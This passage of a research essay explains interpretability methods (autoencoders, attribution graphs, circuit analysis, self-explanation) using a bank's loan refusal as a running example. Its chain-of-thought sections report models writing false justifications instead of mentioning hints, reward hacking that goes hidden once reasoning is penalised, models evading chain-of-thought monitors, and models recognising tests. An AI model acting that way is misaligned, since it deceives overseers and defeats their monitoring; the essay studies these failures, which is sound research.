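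Take the two units from the earlier example, which record whether a text is in French, is about sport or contains a date. A text about sport gives the activations −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder whose patterns match the three features can rebuild these by setting sport to 1 and the other two to 0. With λ at 0.1, its loss is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. An autoencoder whose patterns stand for single units going up or down can also rebuild the activations perfectly, but it needs 0.5 of one pattern and 0.87 of another, so its loss is about 0.14. Training therefore favours the patterns for French, sport and dates, although nobody told the autoencoder that these features exist. (Researchers have to limit the length of the patterns, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny values with long patterns.)

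The same loss can favour features that the model does not have. A French text about sport gives 0.5 and 0.87, and rebuilding these from the French and sport patterns gives a loss of 0.20. An autoencoder with room for a fourth pattern can halve that loss by giving French sports texts their own feature. The feature for French is then inactive on those texts, even though they are in French. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

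Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading texts in which it is active. This is error-prone even in arithmetic, where researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 stood for sums that end in 5.

### Whether these are the model's own features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, normally a decent result. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The best design,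 TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active, found 43 per cent. Almost all the features found were among the most common, so the method is least reliable when an auditor is looking for a rare but dangerous feature.

They also tested autoencoders on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, against versions of the autoencoders in which some of the weights were fixed at random values or kept close to where they started. These partly random versions did nearly as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be described, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to the model's answers. The comparison shows that the usual scores can't be used to distinguish a good set of features from a poor one. It doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing, because one of the partly random versions still had considerable freedom, with patterns that could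 turn up to about 37 degrees away from their random starting directions.

In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already tried a more practical test. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that the detector had not seen before. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did this almost perfectly. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks, and further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

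The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and gave research on them a lower priority. They did find one use for them, which was to reveal that harmful and harmless prompts in their dataset differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have exploited that difference. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods on this sort of task too.

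A probe can only look for something that a person has already thought of and collected examples of, and it does not explain how the model uses what the probe finds. The DeepMind result is therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against using them to generate hypotheses. It is also evidence against the hope that autoencoder features are the concepts in which the model works, because no single feature captured "the user wants to do harm", a concept a chatbot plausibly needs.

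### Tracing the steps behind one answer

A list of features leaves out how the model gets from one to the next. An attribution graph is a diagram of those steps for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it around a cross-layer transcoder. Where an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts what the model's ordinary layers do to them. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The training loss has the same two parts as before, an error and a penalty for active features. The procedure is then:

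1. Replace the model's ordinary layers with the transcoder, which gives a more readable stand-in for the model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the real model on the prompt. Keep its attention patterns (which determine what each word takes from earlier words) exactly as they were, and add a correction wherever the stand-in's result differs from the real one. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no explanation of their own.
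3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection.
4. Remove everything that has little effect on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. Suppose the total for a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 2.5, of which 1.2 comes from features for Texas, 0.8 from features for naming a capital and 0.5 from an error node. Then the Texas features account for nearly half of the total, and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

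The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The paper's graph of this completion has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

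A graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by changing the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the explanation "it worked out the state, then named that state's capital" predicts what happens when someone interferes with a step, which we wouldn't expect of an explanation that was only plausible. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended the method.

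### Choosing what to put in place of a part

The California test is a form of activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In the earlier prompt about John and Mary, John gives someone the drink and the next word should be "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and on an altered version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John", and saves every activation from both runs. The researcher then reruns one of the prompts, replacing the activation of a single component with its value from the other. If a value from the altered prompt stops the model from answering "Mary" to the original, the component was necessary for that answer. If a value from the original prompt restores "Mary" in the altered one, the component was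 sufficient.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates a problem with ablation that patching avoids. Yavuz gave a small Qwen model questions about capitals with two options each, and selected the 12 units whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random units to 0 had almost no effect. However, patching the selected units with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The units had nearly the same activations for every question, typically around 2.5, so they couldn't have indicated which capital was right, although the ablation result would suggest by the usual standards that they carry the answer. The model depended on their constant signal, and setting it to 0 disrupted the answer.

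Even a well-chosen intervention may not establish what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing disrupted the song by upsetting other circuits downstream. They recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, and predicting which later activations should change and which should not. The Dallas experiment partly does this, since suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected.

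### How much the graphs cover

By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The stand-in for Haiku had an average error of 21.7 per cent in predicting what the model's layers do, with about 235 features active per token. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5 per cent. Running without corrections, that model's stand-in gave the same most likely next token as the model in half of the cases. The researchers made this test harder by leaving out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

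The graphs can fail for several reasons. In one disguised request for malicious software, almost everything the graph showed for the disguised words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Keeping the attention patterns fixed is another weakness. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that is active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

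A stand-in that gives the right output may also get there in a different way from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged further on. A LessWrong post on cross-layer transcoders shows one way this can happen. In a toy model with known circuits, the transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the penalty for active features encouraged this. For the Dallas prompt, a similar error would hide the Texas step and leave only the shortcut.

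Newer architectures add a further difficulty. In a mixture of experts such as Kimi K3, changing one activation may change which experts are used later. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers then struggle to separate the activation's own effect from the effect of switching experts.

In the most encouraging result of 2026, researchers tried to swap the unspoken step in two-step prompts given to Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded 70 per cent of the time. They wrote those prompts to contain such a step, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can explain 70 per cent of what a model does.

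Graphs also show what happens to an explanation as it gets shorter. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues removed more and more of the less important nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
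| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph to about a ninth of its size lowers the score by a third. Short explanations are less complete, as the premise about short and faithful explanations implies, but they get worse gradually as they shrink, so a reader can choose how much detail to give up. An experienced researcher needs one or two hours to read a graph, and more time to run the tests. That is practical for a disputed loan, but not for every application a bank receives.

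### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can train a network so that there is less to untangle afterwards. Barez and colleagues' survey covers several ways to do this, including limits on how many features are active, how many weights are not 0, or how many earlier words each word can draw on. Weight-sparse networks are the most direct approach. If one layer of 1,000 units feeds into another, there are normally a million weights between them. If training forces all but 10 of each unit's incoming weights to 0, only 10,000 are left, and someone who wants to know why a unit was active has ten connections to check. Superposition also becomes harder, since a feature spread over hundreds of units would need hundreds of connections.

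Another design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns a curve instead of a single weight for each connection, so a person can plot the curve and see what the connection does to its input.

Under Suzuki and Wang's inequality, a sparse network that performs as well as a dense one on a complex task still needs an equally long complete explanation. But the explanation may come in parts that people can understand separately, like an aircraft's documentation. Using a sparse network could be a real option for a model the size of the bank's. It doesn't help explain the large models already in use, which are dense in the relevant sense, and Barez and colleagues expect that researchers will need to analyse finished models for some time.

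### Whether there is only one explanation

If two experts examined the network that refused the loan applicant and each found a different circuit that passed every test, the applicant might wonder which circuit explained the refusal.

Maxime Méloux and others (2025) showed that this can happen in networks trained on toy tasks. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, and several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. One circuit could also have several interpretations. For example, one person might say that the network for sorting objects checks whether the number of properties is odd, and another that it checks for either property and then rules out objects with both. The units h1 and h2 fit both descriptions for all four objects.

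Yavuz looked for alternatives in language models with between one and two billion parameters, starting from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 units from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions and picked 12 units for each. Copying those units' values from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of 12 random units never did.

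Since 12 units have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. The full group was rarely necessary. In the Lion King question, 4 of the 12 units were enough for one model, and in some other questions a single unit was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results. More than one set of units can therefore often be said to have produced the answer.

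Discovered circuits also depend on how researchers look for them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 paper by Méloux and others, which found that circuits changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined the analyst's choices, such as what to replace a removed part with and how to score the result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about John and Mary. Just over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each remaining circuit into a statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

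Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common to the late ones. Standardising the scoring method, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement to 59 per cent. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers named, analysts would still have disagreed 27 per cent of the time. The rate for random circuits was 38 per cent, but the difference was too small to justify filing the statement.

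A defender of circuits could reply that two circuits that look different may be samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D should continue a later A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but each also worked on the other kinds. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also built a task in which small models did follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

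Mahale answers that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable, because their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict. The two results are compatible, since Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Both studies are narrow. Mahale tested one model on one task, and Makou and colleagues mainly studied a simple form of copying. Together, the results suggest that analysts who follow the same procedure may well find the same mechanism underlying different circuits, but that this cannot be assumed when the procedures differ.

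Some of the disagreement may also come from describing the mechanism at too low a level. Hu and colleagues note that an algorithm can stay the same across model sizes and during training even when the components that carry it out change. An applicant does not need to know which units were involved, so if both experts conclude that the network compared repayments with income and then discounted for recent defaults, it hardly matters that they found this in different places. Their disagreement would matter a great deal if one of them found that the network relied on place of birth.

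Anani and colleagues try to make circuits more stable from the start. They take the examples that define a behaviour, delete a random selection of them, search for a circuit in what is left, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it appears in nearly every circuit. They prove that, with high confidence, the result will then stay the same for any r changes to the examples, where

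r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of runs that have to agree. If each run deletes 90 per cent of the examples and 95 per cent of the runs have to agree, r is 5, so someone could add, remove or replace any five examples without affecting the circuit.

These circuits were up to 80 per cent smaller than ordinary ones in language tasks, with the same or better accuracy. For images of crocodiles, the method kept units that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. But the guarantee covers only the choice of examples, not five hundred paraphrased prompts or a different scoring method. Even a perfectly stable circuit could be only one of several that would work.

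### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 for much more effort on this research, partly because people cannot use opaque models where the law requires explainable decisions. He hopes for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the opposite case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, and that nobody understands such systems by starting with their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere. They also doubt that a paragraph could describe the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights. If it could, they reason, developers could have built a far simpler model.

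That argument about size is convincing against a complete explanation of a model, but much weaker against an explanation of one answer, because knowing that Haiku got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas wouldn't help anyone build a simpler Haiku. The comparison with the weather, like Lee's with protons and electrons, also leaves room for higher-level explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend one such approach, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. They object more to working upwards from small parts than to looking inside the model.

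Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. An explanation that keeps only the main pattern loses the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases, as with the rings of stones that defeated KataGo. They also point to the field's poor track record. Some maps that supposedly showed which parts of an image a network relied on hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". Their list omits the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier, and the Texas experiment is hard to reconcile with such a negative judgment. However, later results on autoencoders and circuits mostly support their caution.

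Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic position between the two. They doubt that a model has one true set of concepts, but think an approximate understanding may be enough to debug a failure or detect behavior that deceptively makes a model appear aligned with its developers' aims. They would judge a method by whether it does something useful that simpler methods cannot. For instance, an expert could test whether the bank's network uses place of birth by changing that entry or looking for it with a probe, without mapping the rest of the network.

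This works best when people already know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues defend the more exploratory approach with an example in which they guessed wrong. They expected Haiku to write rhyming couplets by choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But the graph for one couplet showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

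In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat most of the obstacles as open problems that better evaluation and methods may reduce. But they say that turning computation spread over many components into something a person can follow always loses information, and they call this a "fundamental issue". Nobody can yet measure the loss, because that would require understanding the original computation. They would not generally require full understanding of a model before it is used, except perhaps where the stakes are high, and they recommend combining reverse-engineering with tests of the model's behaviour.

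They also warn against trusting a stand-in that shows nothing wrong. The California swap gave good evidence that the Texas step exists in Haiku itself. But if an expert builds a stand-in for the bank's network and finds no feature for place of birth in it, the network may still be using a person's birthplace.

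## Whether a model can explain itself

An experienced researcher needs hours, and access to the weights, to trace one answer through a network. If a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, a refused customer could much more easily ask the model why. The reply would be short and in plain English, so the only doubt would be whether it accurately described how the model reached its decision.

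"Asking the model" can mean several things. The customer can ask for an explanation after the refusal. The bank can have the model write out its reasoning before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought. Or an expert can train a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. These explanations may look alike to the customer, but they come from different processes and go wrong in different ways.

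### Explanations after the answer

When a customer asks why a loan was refused, the model generates its answer one token at a time from the conversation so far, including the refusal. Its attention layers can draw on activations from the earlier words, so some information about the original computation may still be available. But nothing ensures that the model uses it, and its training data contain many human explanations of why banks refuse loans. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when it had added by a different method, probably because it had learned from similar human explanations of addition.

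Models can report some facts about their own activations. Jack Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it. The concept was not in the text, so the model could not find it by reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that Lindsey found models can sometimes name the concept. They often can't, and the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest this is because most of a model's processing lies outside the small set of representations it can report on. A model will still give fluent answers to questions about processing it can't report on.

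### Confident wrong reasons in people

Psychologists have found a similar weakness in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

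In another experiment, students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students hardly ever cited the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway. This defence is weaker in the stockings experiment, because no pair of stockings was better than the others.

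Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's reports were much like the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead apply common theories about why people do things. Such reports are correct when the theory happens to fit.

Researchers can compare how well a language model explains its own answers with how well a different model explains them. If the first model does no better, it has no special knowledge of itself. Barez and colleagues list the idea that models have such knowledge as one of the core hypotheses of interpretability research.

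### Hints that change the answer

A chain of thought has an advantage over an explanation after the fact because its written steps can be part of the computation that leads to the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it writes the next token, so a calculation that needs more steps has to pass partly through the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and others that bounds how much sequential computation a model can do without writing it down.

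But a model can also write one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another route. Researchers test for this by planting an influence, much as Nisbett and Wilson did:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a leaked answer or the user's own opinion.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

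In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often models mentioned a hint when they switched answers after being given it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39 per cent, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

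In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected that omitting a hint is different from misreporting the reasoning. According to Exame, they showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

Suppose a bank employee adds the note "looks like a refusal to me" to a loan application. The model writes that the applicant's income is unstable and refuses the loan. The point about income may have led to the refusal, even if the model would never have raised it without the note. The applicant could contest the claim about income but would not learn about the note. So the low rates from 2025 are good evidence that a chain of thought leaves out important influences, but weak evidence that the written steps play no part in the answer.

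How much the written reasoning reveals also depends on the task. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave hints to models that reason in words and to models that do some of their reasoning in activations. They then tested how well a monitor, a program that checks the model, could detect reliance on the hint. The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words. One relevant property of a task is how tightly the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it. A loan decision probably constrains it only loosely, because a bank can give many respectable reasons for refusing the same person.

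A model's written reasoning can be wrong even when nobody plants a hint. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models solving grade-school maths problems often reached the correct answer with invalid written steps, and did so more often on harder problems. A customer reading a model's explanation of their loan decision might not notice such a mistake as a maths teacher would.

Flawed reasoning can still help people catch a model that misbehaves. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But adding the chain of thought doesn't always help. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of what the related model GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation,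 and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not explain why, but plausible justifications in the text may have misled the monitor, as they might mislead a person.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers can make a chain of thought less informative by trying to improve it. They often train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, such as code that passes tests. Some models find shortcuts, such as code that just returns "true". The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* covers OpenAI's March 2025 research on this. A model's chain of thought often revealed the shortcut, with phrases like "Let's hack". When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out but continued to take shortcuts.

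Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, so someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

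Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty very likely made it mention them less often. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model, but its result agrees with OpenAI's earlier one.

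According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. The same caution would apply to a bank that wanted to penalise its model for mentioning applicants' birthplaces, because the model might stop mentioning them but still use them in its decisions.

Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) encourages the model to preserve information about the output in its reasoning. It does not reward particular behaviours or a monitor's approval, so the model has no specific monitor to learn to evade. After this training, monitors predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. However, a text can predict an output without explaining it. For example, "I am going to refuse this loan" predicts the refusal perfectly but gives no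 reason for it. The method partly addresses this problem, because it also made the written reasoning affect the output more often.

### Reasoning without visible text

This kind of training cannot help with steps that a model never writes down. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability rises with improvements in pretraining, the main stage of training on text.

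The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports AISI's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

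Similarly, according to thezvi's summary of Google's findings, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A chain of thought is therefore likely to be most reliable when the task is long and difficult enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning. A loan application that an employee could assess in ten minutes is probably not such a task. The model may be able to decide before it writes any reasoning, and the text would then be closer to an explanation after the fact.

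### Turning activations into words

If a model's reasoning is in its activations, a tool that translates activations into English could make that reasoning readable without relying on what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published such a tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features.

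The autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at one layer for one token and describes them in words. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Both first practise on summaries of texts, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. They then train together to lower

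loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its description leads to a better rebuild. The researchers report the quality of the rebuild as

score = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If someone who always guessed the average would have an error of 0.5, and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A perfect rebuild scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after practising on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

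Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Rebuilding the activation from the description is a substitute for that check. A good rebuild shows that the description contains information about the particular activation, since the reconstructor has only the description to distinguish that activation from others.

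Accurately reconstructing a model's activations from a description doesn't prove that the description is true. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The wrong king could still help the reconstructor, because activations for texts about the same dynasty are probably similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually get the theme right but the details wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens.

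A good reconstruction also does not prove that the words mean the same to the reconstructor as to a human reader. The loss does not require readable text, and it would be just as low if the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code. The researchers discourage this by starting with ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial writing style.

Like a probe, a description can also be accurate about information that the model never uses. A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and that part could include something as important as the J-space.

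People can check claims about the input by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to refute. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to describe the computation accurately, but the post does not call it false, because no one can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

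Causal tests can help check whether an explanation matches what a model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model's second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time and some results were garbled, but it supports the claim that the model was using a plan like the one described.

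The descriptions have also led researchers to causes they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. One of these questions mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as someone whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

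The researchers used the same tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without writing this in its answer. Nobody can observe such a representation directly, but the descriptions mentioned it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions reflected something real in the model.

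## What makes an explanation meaningful, and when one is needed

Even an accurate description of a network's activations might not help someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. The claim that no meaningful explanation is available therefore depends on what people need from an explanation. Philosophers and psychologists were studying those needs long before anyone had to explain a neural network.

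### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller (2017) reviewed this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, most often what they expected. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Suppose Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was a reason to do either.

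A contrastive explanation says why one outcome occurred instead of another, and it can be much shorter than a full explanation. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Without the comparison to a spider, the explanation would also have to mention the eyes, the wings and the missing stinger. Likewise, an explanation of why a network refused a loan instead of approving it can leave out everything that did not make the difference. The minimum length set by Suzuki and Wang's theorem applies only to complete explanations.

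The answer depends on the foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, why it refused them but approved a colleague, or why it refused them this year after approving them last year. The answer to the last question may be that the bank has retrained its network and nothing about the applicant has changed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanation always involves a contrast, and thinks traditional theories can handle the cases where it does. Even if he is right, loan applicants usually have a foil in mind.

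Miller also found that people pick out one or two causes from many, and that a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. Statistics alone tend to disappoint, because someone who hears that 12 per cent of similar applicants default will still wonder why.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, draws on several philosophers to say what it takes to understand why something is so. A person needs an explanation that is largely correct, though it may be highly idealised. They must accept it on good grounds and be able to draw conclusions from it. In Alison Hills's version, they must also be able to say what would happen if the facts were slightly different. A loan applicant who understands that their income was too low for the repayments can work out that a smaller loan might be approved. It is harder for the applicant to get good grounds for accepting the explanation,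 because they usually have only the bank's word, and the bank may care more about sounding convincing than being accurate.

### Simplifying without misleading

An explanation can be useful without being literally true. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points with no size, which is false but gives the right predictions for ordinary gases. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", and *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) applies the idea to opaque models. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model can't be expected to understand it as a computer scientist does, so they need a simpler explanation.

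In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley distinguishes useful simplifications from rationalisations, which are plausible stories with no real connection to what the system did. In one project, a neural network played the video game *Frogger* while a second network explained its moves. The second network had learned from people who explained their own moves in similar situations. Its explanations sounded natural, but they described what a person might have been thinking. Grimsley argues that high-stakes decisions require an account of how the system actually reached its output, not how it could have.

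One way to tell the two apart is to change something and see whether the explanation still predicts the result. The two-step explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas passed this test even though it leaves out a shortcut, whereas Haiku's own explanation that it carried the 1 would have failed.

### One refusal and three explanations

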